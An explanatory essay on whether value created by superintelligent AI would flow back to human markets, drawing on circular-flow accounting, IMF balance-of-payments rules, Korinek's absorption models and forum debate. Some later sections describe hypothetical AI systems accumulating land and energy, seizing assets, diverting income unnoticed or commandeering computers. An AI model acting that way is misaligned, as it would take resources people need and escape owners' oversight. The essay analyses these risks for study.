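# Whether value created by superintelligent systems would flow back to human markets

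## The claim that value would flow in and not come back

People and firms already pay for artificial intelligence, but writers on its economics disagree about whether people would get comparable value back if AI systems came to outperform them at nearly everything. On one view, AI would resemble earlier machines. It would earn money for its owners, bring income to its suppliers and make goods cheaper, and people would receive most of the value it produced. On the other view, value would follow a one-way flow, in which AI systems would trade mainly with each other and people would give them energy, land, money and effort but get nothing of comparable worth in return.

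If a shipbuilder pays $100,000 today for a hull design drawn up by an AI system, the money goes to the company that runs the system. The company pays its engineers, its electricity supplier, its lenders and the tax office, and keeps the rest for its shareholders or for another data centre. If the system itself owned what it earned, it might buy electricity from a human-owned power station, which would return the money to people within the month. It might pay a second AI system to improve its software, and the second might pay a third. It might also buy the power station, or leave the money in an account. In every case the shipbuilder still has the hull design, which is easy to forget when people describe value as "flowing in".

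Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means an AI system, or a population of them, that outperforms humans at practically every task. Nobody has built one, so any statement about how it would earn or spend rests on assumptions. The US government now also uses the term more broadly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order binds only the executive branch and does not change the definition in US law, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. The President's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. For now, a US agency that writes about super intelligence may mean ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

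### Where a payment ordinarily goes

Federal Reserve Education's *GDP*, a teaching text, traces what happens to the money a customer pays for a meal at a diner. Alice, the owner, uses it to buy potatoes from a farmer, pay her server and make a payment on her equipment loan, and she keeps the rest as profit. The farmer then spends his share, and the cycle begins again. Economists call this the circular flow of income. Households supply firms with labour, land and capital and buy what the firms make, so money flows in one direction and goods and services flow in the other.

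According to textbooks such as Macmillan's *Module 2*, the money flowing into each market or sector of the circular-flow diagram equals the money flowing out. This rule does not mean that a machine's earnings must come back to people, because it counts savings as money flowing out. In Macmillan's *An Expanded Circular-Flow Diagram*, household savings pass through the financial markets into investment by firms and borrowing by governments, so a saver's money moves on even though the saver has bought nothing. An AI system that put all its earnings into more data centres would also satisfy the rule.

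The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Circular Flow* lists the payments that households receive from firms: wages, interest, rents and profits. Value created by AI could likewise return to human markets through wages for people the AI sector employs, purchases from humans (such as electricity or a lease on the land under a data centre), dividends and interest to shareholders and lenders, or taxes, which a government can pass on.

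Value can also return in a fifth form, as cheaper goods rather than as a payment. If the shipbuilder would have paid $1 million for the hull design but pays $100,000, it gains $900,000 that does not appear in the AI company's accounts. Economists call this gain consumer surplus. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a large consumer surplus. It argues that where people can measure the result of a task, automation spreads fast, and prices stop following wages and fall towards the cost of energy and computing power. On this account, profit then moves to whoever holds the physical inputs and to whoever checks and insures the output. The prediction is theoretical and depends on competition, since a seller without rivals can keep the savings instead of lowering prices. The paper also predicts that buyers will pay a premium for goods with proof of human origin, and for teaching and mentoring.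 But these are mostly purchases by humans from humans, and they count as a return from AI only where the buyer's money came from the AI sector, for example as a dividend.

Nearly all of these routes change if the AI system has no owner. When a system has an owner, its income belongs to that owner, who decides what to do with it, as with income from a ship or a patent. A system acting on its own account owns what it earns and decides how to spend it. People then receive dividends only if they hold shares in it, its purchases depend on its goals, and tax depends on whether a state can collect.

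*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for letting AI agents pay one another through a blockchain, contrasts humans, who sell their time and skills for wages, with machines, which need only electricity and must be given goals from outside. On this account, it seems a machine would want nothing for itself. But machines also need chips, buildings and cooling, and the fact that a goal comes from outside does not determine where the money ends up. A system instructed to keep improving itself could spend every dollar on computing power without any drive of its own, and the person who gave the instruction might never get the money back.

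Economists often don't say which kind of AI they have in mind. In a comment on *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a professor of economics complained that colleagues typically assume AI will always be a tool that people use. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit makes much the same complaint about writing on the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability in all areas. He writes that economists let the numbers change but keep the structure of the economy the same, an approach he grants mostly worked for earlier technologies.

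### Two economies side by side

The plainest version of the claim that value would flow in and not come back is in "Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium", which the pseudonymous contributor mkualquiera posted on the forum LessWrong on 27 February 2025. Mkualquiera observes that most discussions of superintelligence end in extinction or utopia, and proposes another ending, in which the human and machine economies separate and then run in parallel with hardly any contact.

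The post by mkualquiera attributes four features to superintelligence. Value that goes into it "likely never returns to human markets in recognizable form", its dealings soon become too complex for people to understand, they happen too fast for people to take part, and capital, talent and computing power drift towards building it. mkualquiera argues that these features would take superintelligence out of the human economy, whereas steam engines and electricity stayed inside it. The machines would settle where computing is easiest, in orbit, in the deep ocean or on asteroids, and would use resources that people do not value. The post invents names for these resources, like "hyperwaffles", to make the point that humans could no more grasp them than a medieval peasant could grasp blockchain mining. People would go back to farming, crafts, art and looking after one another, and to their descendants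 it might seem that superintelligence had never happened. On this view, the danger lies in forcing the machines to stay, because they would then compete for the things people need.

The post argues by analogy and contains no model, equations or prices. It names what the machines want but does not explain it. Its main analogies are to black holes, which let things in but not out, and to islands such as Australia and the Galápagos. The black hole is an awkward choice because the post cites its slow evaporation through Hawking radiation as an example of a severed connection, yet that radiation carries the hole's energy back out into the universe. Water cut the islands off from the mainland, but whether anything would cut AI off from its customers is the question in dispute.

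The four features support the claim less than they seem to. One of them is the one-way flow itself, so the argument assumes part of its conclusion. Speed and complexity keep people out of the transactions but don't determine who gets the proceeds. Trading programs on stock exchanges are already too fast for any human to join in, and their profits go to the people who own them. The remaining feature, the pull on capital, talent and computing power, involves things people value a good deal, which is hard to reconcile with a future in which the machines seek only what people don't value.

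Research on AI agents supports part of this claim. *Agentic Web* (2025) describes agents that produce workflows, tool descriptions and datasets for other agents to use, in closed loops that run faster than people could coordinate. But somebody can still own such a loop, and somebody has to pay for its electricity. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent economies by whether they arise spontaneously or by design and by how permeable they are to the human economy. They judge that the present course leads to a vast and highly permeable agent economy, with a risk of instability and greater inequality. Such an economy would be closely connected to human markets, though their judgement extrapolates from today's agents and might not hold for a superintelligence.

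### What the commenters objected

The most damaging objection came from osmarks, who compared the sentence about one-way flows with the one about resources that humans do not value. If the machines also value things that people can use, those things flow into the machine economy and never come back, which "does not actually seem good for us or the same thing as effective isolation". Two truly separate economies exchange nothing. If energy and metals leave the human economy and nothing comes back, humans are losing a competition with the machines.

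mkualquiera accepted that this would be competition and gave reasons for thinking it unlikely. Usable resources are far more plentiful off the Earth than on it; greater intelligence tends to value different things; making substitutes should take less energy than fighting over existing supplies; and people could agree to give up some of what both sides want, for instance by building aeroplanes out of wood composites instead of aluminium. osmarks took these in turn. For a system that starts on Earth, the Earth's materials are the easy ones to reach. Humans have higher wants than bacteria do, and satisfying them has meant farming and strip-mining on a vast scale. Taking resources from humans would hardly count as a contest for a superintelligence, so there is little effort to save by going elsewhere. And people would still need lots of things that the machines probably want.

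The commenter mkualquiera answered this partly on grounds of scale, writing that the Earth holds only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass-energy, so humanity need only be marginally harder to take apart than the rest. The figure is about right, but nearly all of the rest is the Sun, and another commenter had already suggested that a superintelligence might block the Earth's sunlight for a year or ten to gain computing power.

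More important for the claim as a whole, mkualquiera named three cases in which the separation model would break down:

- the superintelligence runs short of resources early on, before it has developed alternatives;
- some resource has no substitute and exists only in the human domain;
- the superintelligence's goals specifically require things that humans value.

The post's author thinks all of them improbable. The early shortage is hard to dismiss, because AI systems already run on land, electricity and chips that people have other uses for, and a superintelligence would have to start with the same resources. Later in the thread mkualquiera more or less concedes this, granting that needs overlap more while machine technology still resembles human technology. When a commenter doubted that people would survive the transition, mkualquiera replied that separation describes only the end state,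 that the path to it would be extremely dangerous, and that it would be best not to build superintelligence at all. The separation also would not maintain itself, because if people later built new superintelligences to serve the human economy, the first one would come to see them as a threat.

One reader asked whether complete separation meant that no disease would ever be cured. According to mkualquiera, it need not, because the machines could hand over a cure once, like a blueprint, while giving up almost nothing, perhaps to protect themselves against desperate humans. This is a very large exception, since a cure for ageing might well be worth more to people than everything they had put in. Value would then flow back to humans without anyone paying for it.

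### Three readings of the claim

"Value" in the original sentence can mean several things, and evidence about one of them may tell very little about the others.

The claim can mean that money would not come back. The shipbuilder's $100,000 would stay in a machine's account, or pass from machine to machine, and never reach a human seller, shareholder or government. In principle this could be observed, because the AI sector would take in more money from people than it pays out to them. A single case does less harm than one might expect, since the shipbuilder has received a hull in exchange for what is only a balance in the machine's account. The harm falls on other people whose incomes depended on that money being spent.

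Value can also mean real resources, such as energy, land, materials and hours of work. People can lose these even while money keeps circulating normally. Suppose a machine pays a farmer a good price for a field and covers it with servers. The farmer spends the money, but there is less wheat for anyone to buy. Unless the servers produce something for people that makes up for the lost wheat, people as a whole are poorer, however much the farmer was paid. The objection from osmarks concerns this reading, which is by far the most serious because people need real goods, such as food, to live.

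Value might instead come back in a form that markets do not price or that people fail to recognise. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) gives a reason to expect some of this. As the cost of copying a diagnosis or an explanation approaches zero, its price can collapse even though it still greatly benefits the person who receives it. Control over computing power, data or distribution can keep other prices high without any matching benefit. The paper also argues that lost wages are not evidence of lost human worth. Most people rely on wages to buy goods, however, so it calls for claims on AI production that do not depend wholly on having a job.

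People can also be paid for activity that brings little human benefit. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) uses the term "human-detached economic activity" for business that has little connection to human well-being, such as zero-sum financial speculation. According to the paper, the need for human beings has so far limited such activity, but this constraint may weaken if profitable companies come to be staffed mainly by AI. A state that no longer needs its people as taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to invest in them, as happens today in rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. So payments to some humans could continue, and look healthy in the statistics, while most people benefited little from them.

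This last reading is also the easiest to abuse. If nobody can recognise the value that comes back, no observation could show whether any did, and both sides can claim whatever they like. The reading can be checked only when it is tied to a specific outcome, such as how long people live or how many hours they must work for a week's food.

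## What accounting shows about payments between humans and machines

The claim about money is the easiest version to check, because every payment one party makes is received by another. Suppose the AI sector (all data centres, model development and AI services) trades with the human economy as if it were a single country, acting on its own account. In one year it sells people services for 100 and buys electricity, chips and labour from them for 60. These figures are invented because company accounts provide only some of the real ones.

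People have received services worth 100 and handed over goods and work worth 60. Gifts aside, they must have covered the other 40 with claims, meaning rights to future goods or income, such as money, loans, shares or land titles. A banknote counts because its holder can buy goods with it later. This gives an identity, an equation that holds by definition:

*human purchases from the AI sector − its purchases from humans = change in its net claims on humans*

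"Net" means the claims that the AI sector holds on people, minus the claims that people hold on it. Here the change is 100 − 60 = 40. If the AI sector bought more than it sold, the change would be negative, and people would be building up claims on it.

Countries keep the same kind of account, called the balance of payments, under rules set by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that sells more abroad than it buys ends the year owning more of the rest of the world, or owing it less. The IMF's *Selected Issues in Integrated Balance of Payments and International Investment Position Analysis*, a draft chapter of its manual, adds items that this simple version omits. Existing claims earn interest, dividends and rent. They also gain or lose value when prices move, and some claims appear or vanish without any transaction. In the chapter's example, a country gains 113 in net claims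 from trade and transfers and 33 from investment income, but loses 25 to price changes and 21 to other causes, for a total gain of 100. An AI sector that owned land could therefore gain net claims in a year even if it sold nothing, because land prices rose.

The IMF warns against reading causes into such equations, which define how quantities are related and do not describe how anyone behaves. The identity also covers only what crosses the border between machines and people. If machines bought 100 from people and sold them 100, the balance would be zero, whether or not the machines had also built a thousand data centres from materials they mined themselves.

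The result also depends on who owns the AI sector. If people own it, the 40 is their profit. The IMF's rules treat a foreign subsidiary's profit as its owners' income even when the subsidiary keeps it, as though the owners had received the money and reinvested it. By the same treatment, the AI sector holds 40 more in claims on its customers and its owners hold 40 more in claims on the AI sector, so the two changes cancel out. Nothing has passed from people to machines, although some people may have gained at the expense of others.

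### Following the 40

Suppose the AI sector keeps the 40 as money and never spends it. As a group people have received services worth 100 for 60 in goods and work and 40 in paper, which is a better bargain in real goods than balanced trade would have been. As with the shipbuilder's $100,000, the harm falls on whoever would have earned the missing money. (Output whose income nobody spends is what some commentators call "ghost GDP".)

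Money, however, is the only item in the example that people can produce at almost no cost. A central bank can create another 40 and buy government bonds with it, or a government can pay it out to households, and total spending can recover, though the new money may not reach the people who lost their incomes. The AI sector would also still have its hoard, which would reach 800 after twenty years. If it then spent the hoard all at once, it would bid against people for a limited supply of goods, and prices would rise unless the central bank withdrew money from circulation.

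If the AI sector lends the 40 to people instead, they can spend it this year but must repay it with interest. Suppose they borrow every year at 5% to cover both the gap of 40 and the interest on earlier loans. They owe about 500 after ten years, and from the sixteenth year the interest alone exceeds 40. The IMF says this feedback between debts and deficits can cause instability. It also notes that lenders may keep financing a deficit for a long time if the borrower invests the money productively. People who used the loans to build power stations that earned 8% could easily service the debt. If they spent the loans on holidays, the lender might stop lending, and the adjustment could be abrupt.

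The AI sector might instead spend the 40 on human goods. Its purchases then rise to 100, its claims do not change, and all the money returns to people. People are left with 40 less in goods than when the AI sector kept the money, even though this outcome looks best if only the money is counted. They may hardly notice the loss if the machines bought portraits, but they will if the machines bought grid electricity in a cold winter.

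Finally, the AI sector could buy land and shares. The money returns at once to the people who sold them, and the AI sector gets the rents and dividends. At a yield of 4%, land worth 40 brings in 1.6 a year, which the AI sector can put toward buying more land. The identity still holds, because the IMF's rules treat foreign-owned land as a claim on an imaginary local company that owns it.

A central bank can create more money but not more land, and a landowner can stop renting to people. Hoarded money does little harm until its holder uses it to buy the farmland, water or power that people need to live. The size of the AI sector's surplus is therefore a poor measure of the danger, since a surplus of 40 spent on farmland every year could do far more harm than a surplus of 400 left in a vault.

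Oil exporters have faced the same choice. *Recycling Petrodollars*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Higgins, Klitgaard and Lerman, compared the exporters' accounts for 2002 with forecasts for 2006. Annual export revenue rose by $981 billion, of which $473 billion went on imports and $483 billion on foreign assets. Buying those assets amounted to lending oil-importing countries the money to pay for their oil.

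The money returned unevenly to the countries that had paid it. For each extra dollar spent on imports from the oil exporters, China got back 60 cents in extra sales to them, the euro area 41, the United States 20 and Japan 18. A similar split could occur among people, with electricity suppliers selling a great deal to the AI sector and translators selling it nothing.

Spending also lagged behind income. In data for 1973 to 2005, Higgins and colleagues found that a 10% jump in export revenue typically raised imports by less than 4% after six months. After three years, part of the revenue gain had faded, and imports were up 6.6%, slightly more than revenue. So a surplus in the AI sector's early years would not prove that the money would never return to human markets.

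Over a longer period, more of the oil money came back through trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) counted over $12 trillion of oil revenue between 2002 and 2011. About 85% went on foreign goods and services, including wages that foreign workers sent home, and about 15% went into foreign assets. Besides government bonds, oil exporters and tycoons bought European football clubs and department stores (Cyprus Mail, *Petrodollar rush may disappoint Western financiers*, 2022).

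Oil exporters import goods because their people want food, cars and medicine. A machine economy has no such population, so the oil figures are no guide to how much it would spend on human goods.

### What balanced books do not prevent

The identity can hold however badly people fare. The IMF's *Other Changes in Financial Assets and Liabilities Account* defines a transaction as an interaction by mutual agreement or by operation of the law. If the AI sector seized shares worth 40 in a power company and paid nothing, that would not be a transaction. Statisticians would record it as an "other change in volume", adding 40 to the AI sector's assets and subtracting 40 from the former owners', so the accounts would still balance. Whether a superintelligence would seize assets rather than buy them depends on its motives and strength, which the accounts don't record.

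Default is also compatible with the identity. If people who owed the AI sector 500 went bankrupt, the sector would write off the debt, removing its asset and their liability. The IMF does not treat a debtor's refusal to pay as cancellation, so a debt people refused to pay would stay on the books, though this would not help the creditor collect. Default could help people if the machines held mostly financial claims on them, but it would hurt them if the machines had bought people's land on credit and then stopped paying.

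People can also agree to terms that ruin them. The identity records a sale at the price paid, regardless of what the item was worth to the seller. If a family sells its only well for a week's food, the accounts show a sale paid in full. An AI sector that controlled the food supply could acquire many such vital assets on similar terms without ever showing a surplus.

### Money going round and round

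The accounts for a single year don't show where money ends up if the same spending habits continue. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models this with a fixed amount of money and a series of rounds. Applied to humans and AI, the model has humans spend a fraction *p* of their money on AI in each round and the rest among themselves. The AI spends a fraction *q* of its money on humans and the rest on itself.

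The shares stop changing when equal amounts cross in each direction. If *h* is the human share of all money, this happens when *p* × *h* = *q* × (1 − *h*), which gives

*h* = *q* / (*p* + *q*)

Mathematically, the money behaves like probability in a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The value of *h* comes from the chain's stationary distribution, the set of probabilities that stays the same from one step to the next.

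Suppose humans spend 40% of their money on AI in each round (*p* = 0.4). If the AI spends 10% of its money on humans (*q* = 0.1), the human share of all money settles at 0.1/0.5, or 20%. If the AI spends 1%, the human share settles at about 2.4%. Once the shares settle, about 8% of all money crosses in each direction every round in the first case and about 1% in the second. Trade is then balanced in both cases, so the AI's claims stop growing. Accounts covering only this later period would show no surplus in either economy, even though humans hold only about 2.4% of the money in the second.

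If *q* = 0, money flows only one way and the human share falls toward zero. If humans start with 50% of the money, they have 30% after one round, 18% after two and 0.3% after ten.

Cai and colleagues then let each side choose its own fraction so as to get the most utility, or benefit, per round in the long run. They look for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices that nobody can improve on by changing only their own. Say that a human gets utility *a* from a dollar spent at home and *b* from a dollar spent on AI. (The paper's formulas and figure use *b* in this sense, though one sentence of its text swaps it with the letter for the AI's purchases from humans.) The human's long-run utility per round is the human share of money multiplied by the average utility per dollar:

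*V* = *q* × [*p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *a*] / (*p* + *q*)

Spending more on AI raises *V* only if *b*/*a* is greater than (1 + *q*)/*q*. This threshold is lowest when the AI spends all its money on humans (*q* = 1). It then equals 2, so a dollar must still buy more than twice as much value from the AI as from other humans. A dollar spent on other humans is still in human hands in the next round, while the AI holds a dollar spent on it for a round before returning it. Humans who buy everything from such an AI therefore hold only half the money on average, so each dollar must buy twice as much for them to break even.

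The threshold rises steeply as the AI spends less on humans. It is 11 when *q* = 0.1 and 101 when *q* = 0.01, and when *q* = 0 no AI service is good enough. The same rule applies to the AI's purchases. Unless each side can at least double its utility per dollar by buying from the other, the only equilibrium has no trade.

Refusing to trade remains an equilibrium even when both sides would gain a great deal from trading, because anyone who buys from a partner that never buys back runs out of money. If both gains are more than double, there are two more equilibria: each side buys everything from the other, or each buys a part. Buying everything gives the highest total utility, but nothing in the model guarantees that the two sides will do so.

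Cai and colleagues model superintelligence with two powerful AI agents and two humans, and assume that a dollar spent on either AI brings any buyer more than a dollar spent on either human. Neither AI buys from humans, because it would get more for each dollar by spending it on itself, and would also keep the dollar. Any human who keeps buying from an AI eventually runs out of money, so in equilibrium humans do not buy from the AIs either, and get none of the benefits the AIs could have provided.

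They may prefer a weaker supplier for the same reason. In a numerical example with three agents, one supplier gives the buyer 9.8 units of utility per dollar and spends 1% of its money with the buyer. Another gives only 1 unit per dollar but spends half its money with the buyer. The buyer does best with the second supplier, but only slightly, getting about 0.274 units per round against 0.271 when calculated from the paper's figures.

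### How much depends on the assumptions

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that nobody can produce anything without money, even for their own use. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors, states explicitly that an agent without wealth can neither buy services nor do the job itself. But a farmer with no cash can still grow and eat his own potatoes, and a town whose money had all gone to machines could issue a new currency and carry on trading.

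The model is about money, but its bleakest result seems to make more sense for a real resource that people need for production, such as land. People who traded away their fields to an AI that never gave any back really would lose the ability to provide for themselves.

Cai and colleagues also hold the total amount of money fixed and leave money creation by central banks to later work. Money creation could change the *q* = 0 case considerably. If a central bank replaced whatever people had paid to the AI in each round, the AI's hoard would grow without limit, while people went on receiving services in exchange for new money. This could last only while the AI accepted the money, and a machine that never meant to buy anything from people would have no obvious reason to accept it.

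The model has no prices either, so a dollar always buys the same benefit from a given seller. In a real market, people with 2.4% of the money would probably charge less for their work and their electricity. A dollar spent on humans would then buy more, and the AI might raise *q*. The model rules this out by assuming that AI always offers better value per dollar. How far human prices could fall before people could no longer live on their earnings is a separate problem.

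The model also leaves out investment, so a person who buys a service from the AI enjoys it once and is no more productive afterwards. That may be true of a film, but not of a vaccine or a better seed, which could raise what people get from their own work for decades. A single such purchase could be worthwhile even if the money never returned. The model also omits dividends, so it describes an AI sector that people do not own.

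The model also assumes that spending habits never change and that only the distant future counts. The second assumption leaves out what happens before the distribution of money settles. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012), which models agents exchanging token money, this period matters because the agents value the present more than the future. Its effect becomes negligible only if they are patient enough.

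Yang and colleagues let choices depend on wealth and time, and give an example with two people, one AI and a single unit of wealth. The first person gets 100 units of utility by buying from the AI but 5 by buying from the second person. The second gets 80 from the AI and 100 from the first person. The AI gets 1,000 by serving itself, so it keeps the wealth. If the first person buys from the AI, he gets 100 once and neither person can buy anything again, whereas if the two people buy only from each other, he gets 5 every second round forever.

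The repeated 5 adds up to more than 100 only for someone who values the next round at more than about 97.5% of the present one. Most people are probably that patient if a round lasts a month. But if it lasts a year, someone who discounts the future at 5% a year would take the 100, and the wealth would be gone. The result depends on the length of a round, which the example does not specify.

Patience may not be enough when there are many buyers. An agent in these models can stand for a whole country, and the doubling rule suits a buyer that large because money spent within a country mostly stays there. A dollar spent by one household is unlikely to return to that household, whether it goes to a neighbour or to a machine. The household gets the full benefit of the machine's better service and bears only a tiny part of the loss to everyone else, so it has little reason not to buy from the machine.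 A country that wanted to act on the doubling rule would probably need measures like tariffs and buy-local policies, which Cai and colleagues suggest as further uses for their method.

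## Models of an economy that machines run for themselves

The economist Anton Korinek argues in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) that an economy does not need human customers. He calls it a fallacy to believe, as many people do, that machines which impoverished people would soon have nobody to sell to. A steel mill needs buyers, but it can sell to a factory that makes robots for other factories just as well as to one that makes family cars.

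Suppose 100 robots make 12 parts each in a year. Each robot wears out 10 parts a year, and building a new one takes 20. Of the 1,200 parts, 1,000 go into repairs and the other 200 become ten new robots. Every part is sold without a human buying anything. If nothing slows it, this economy grows by 10% a year and has about 259 robots after ten years. Economists call buying new robots investment, which is part of total spending just as consumption is.

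Growth stops when the robots run short of something they cannot make, such as land. If crowding cuts each robot's output to 10 parts, repairs use up all 10. The robots still sell everything they make after growth stops.

Firms today usually invest because they expect to eventually sell something to consumers. The example doesn't explain why anyone would keep the robots running without that prospect. Korinek's framework avoids the problem by counting what machines use up the same way it counts what people consume.

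### Humans and machines in one equation

In textbook economics, people consume goods, supply labour and have preferences, while machines are objects that people invest in. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) treats both as entities that absorb resources, supply services and multiply or die out. A group's absorption is the goods and resources it uses up to maintain, improve or multiply itself. Machines, like weeds, can absorb resources without being conscious. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, and he considers the economic function the same.

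Total output, *Y*, depends on both kinds of labour and on a fixed resource, *T*, which stands for land or energy:

*Y* = *F*(human labour, machine labour, *T*)

Humans and machines between them use up everything the economy produces:

*human absorption + machine absorption = Y*

Each population then grows or shrinks according to how much its members absorb. At subsistence level, it stays the same size.

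These equations fit an ordinary factory economy, where machines wear out and people replace them through investment. They also fit a farm with horses. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, points out that humans and horses lived in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless in agriculture. Horses owned no land, so they had no other income once their work lost its value. People own land, so the comparison holds only if they lose it.

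The fixed resource matters because everything else can multiply. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a future in which people could accumulate both ordinary capital and intelligent machines without limit. Humans and machines would then compete for whatever remained in fixed supply.

### From partnership to competition

Korinek's absorption frontier shows which combinations of human and machine numbers an economy could sustain indefinitely. He works through a simple case with a single good:

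*Y* = *T*^α × (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1−α)

Here *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivities, and α is the share of output that the owners of the fixed resource receive as rent in competitive markets.

As an invented example, suppose that α is one half, *T* is 100 units of land, human productivity is 1, and every human and every machine needs one unit of output to keep going. Output is then 10 × √(number of humans + *A*ₘ × number of machines). Without machines, the land supports 100 humans, who produce 100 units and use them all.

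If machines are 1.5 times as productive as humans, they compete with people from the start. An economy with 48 machines can support only 72 humans, and one with 150 machines can support none. People gain from a machine only if it is more than twice as productive as a human. This is because humans in the example own the land and live partly on rent, whereas a machine has to cover its upkeep from its work alone, and the combined work of humans and machines earns only half of output.

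At a productivity of 6, machines are well past that threshold:

| Machines | Humans | Output | Share of land that humans own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 120 | 180 | 300 | 100% |
| 240 | 160 | 400 | 70% |
| 400 | 100 | 500 | 36% |
| 600 | 0 | 600 | 0% |

The first 120 machines produce far more than they use, and the surplus supports another 80 people. Beyond that point, each extra machine uses more than it adds to output, so human numbers fall. With 600 machines, no humans are left, and the machines use all 600 units they produce, as the robots did when their growth had stopped.

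Output is highest in this last row, so someone who looked only at total output would think the economy was doing very well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a similar possibility, a technologically advanced society in which there is nobody whose welfare counts. He calls it a "Disneyland with no children". If machines could enjoy what they absorbed, someone would benefit from the output, but people would have lost just as much.

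Where the economy ends up in the table depends on who owns the land. At the human maximum of 180, people receive 30 units for their work and 150 in rent, while each machine earns exactly its upkeep. Korinek interprets this state in two ways: humans may own everything, including the machines, or the machines may be "emancipated but broke". On the second interpretation, an AI system could own all its earnings and still have nothing to save, because competition from other machines holds its pay down to the cost of its electricity and repairs. To become rich, it would have to acquire land or find a way to earn more than its upkeep.

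Korinek also states an "Iron Law of Population" for a more general version with many goods. If machines keep getting more productive, the number of humans and the value of an extra hour of their work both fall towards zero, with three exceptions. People survive if AI systems have no property rights, so the economy stays at the human maximum. They survive if AI systems have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human goods, as mkualquiera hoped when proposing separate economies. They also survive if AI systems need something that only human labour can help to make.

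The slides contain no proof of the law, which seems to depend on people losing their land. In the example, if machine productivity doubled from 6 to 12 and humans kept 36% of the land, rent and pay together would support about 188 people instead of 100. Better machines make the land more valuable, which benefits anyone who still owns some.

Two other assumptions affect the result. In the model, the human population grows until everyone lives at subsistence, even at the human maximum. Real populations need not behave this way, and the same 180 units could give 100 people 1.8 units each. The formula also adds human and machine labour together, so machines can do everything humans do, including building and repairing machines. If the two were multiplied instead, output without humans would be zero and the last row of the table would disappear.

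### How machines could come to control resources

People own practically everything today, so an economy that starts from here would start with human control of resources near its maximum. Korinek describes two ways machines could gain control of more resources.

AI systems could acquire land and other resources within the system of property rights, by starting out with an endowment, by being more productive or by being more patient. Suppose a field earns a farmer 3 a year and he discounts future income at 5%. The field is worth 60 to him. An AI system that could earn 6 a year from it and discounted at 2% would pay up to 300. The farmer would have good reason to sell, and so would his neighbours. But if they spent the money, their grandchildren would inherit neither the fields nor the payment.

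Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, therefore suggest that it may be necessary to limit people's ability to sell such resources to AI. People could then keep a kind of "reservation" in an economy dominated by AI. A fixed piece of land would not be enough, since people also need energy, which they use up. For energy, they propose permanent rights of use or a regular income that rises with prices. They add that this works only as long as superintelligent systems respect the rights.

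Machines could also gain resources outside the property system, by force or by exploiting their superior intelligence. Korinek's example is a computer virus, which uses other people's machines without paying. Less dramatically, machines could collect what economists call an agency rent, the extra that an employee or manager can keep because the owner cannot check the work properly. A superintelligence running a power company could perhaps divert much of its income without breaking into anything.

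According to Korinek and Stiglitz, the early stages would look good to most people. AI would put only modest pressure on scarce resources, many of which (such as silicon) people hardly use, and humanity as a whole would gain from trade. Later, as the AI population grew, land and energy would become too expensive for many people. The human population could then fall without anyone starving, if people had fewer children because they could not afford the space and education they wanted for them. So twenty prosperous years would not disprove the theory, although they would give people time to secure their share of the land.

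All this assumes that AI systems would try to acquire resources. The usual argument that they would comes from Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", and Bostrom later developed it. The argument is that a system is more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, improves itself and controls more resources. More computers would help a system whether its goal is to prove theorems or cure malaria. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up using all the world's productive resources to make them.

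The argument that resources are useful is convincing, because extra resources rarely make a goal harder to reach if they cost nothing. But Korinek's slides describe "unbounded" accumulation, which requires a goal that more resources always advance. A system whose job was to keep a seed bank cold for a century would need reliable power and some spare parts. Another thousand power stations would add very little, though the system might still acquire a few as backups. Acquiring resources can also be costly or dangerous, for instance if people respond by switching the system off. And the drive to acquire resources doesn't determine how a system gets them. It could buy land from people, for example, in which case they would receive the money.

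### Debts and shareholders

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, studied machine labour twenty years before Korinek's slides. He announced a first version of his model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). In the fuller paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, intelligent machines can take over any human job, and their number can grow as fast as the demand for labour. If the economy is growing at 4.3% a year and computer prices halve every two years, the arrival of such machines raises growth to 45% a year, and world output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

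In Hanson's model, pay per worker, human or machine, falls about as fast as computer prices, but human incomes can rise rapidly if people keep a constant share of capital. Investors will pay for a new machine only in return for part of what it earns. They can own the machine, or it can be autonomous and repay the cost of its construction as a debt. Either way, value returns to people even though their own work has become nearly worthless.

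The paper also cited a highly uncertain projection that world output would begin doubling every year or two around 2025. That has not happened, but the argument about ownership depends on whether machines honour their debts, not on when such growth begins.

Scott Alexander's speculative essay *Ascended Economy?* describes an economy that gradually stops serving human purposes. In its example, the inventor, workers, managers and shareholders of a car battery company each take part for their own reasons. The company replaces them one by one with algorithms and robots, because each replacement is profitable. Eventually it sells batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. In the simplest case, two firms trade with each other forever, one turning steel into mining robots and the other using mining robots to produce steel.

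Alexander doubts that machines would come to run an economy for themselves except by accident. He argues that the first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop of companies that serves no one. He also thinks that people would remain the "stockholders of last resort", because a chain of companies that own other companies must end with a human. He isn't certain of this and asks readers whether it is right.

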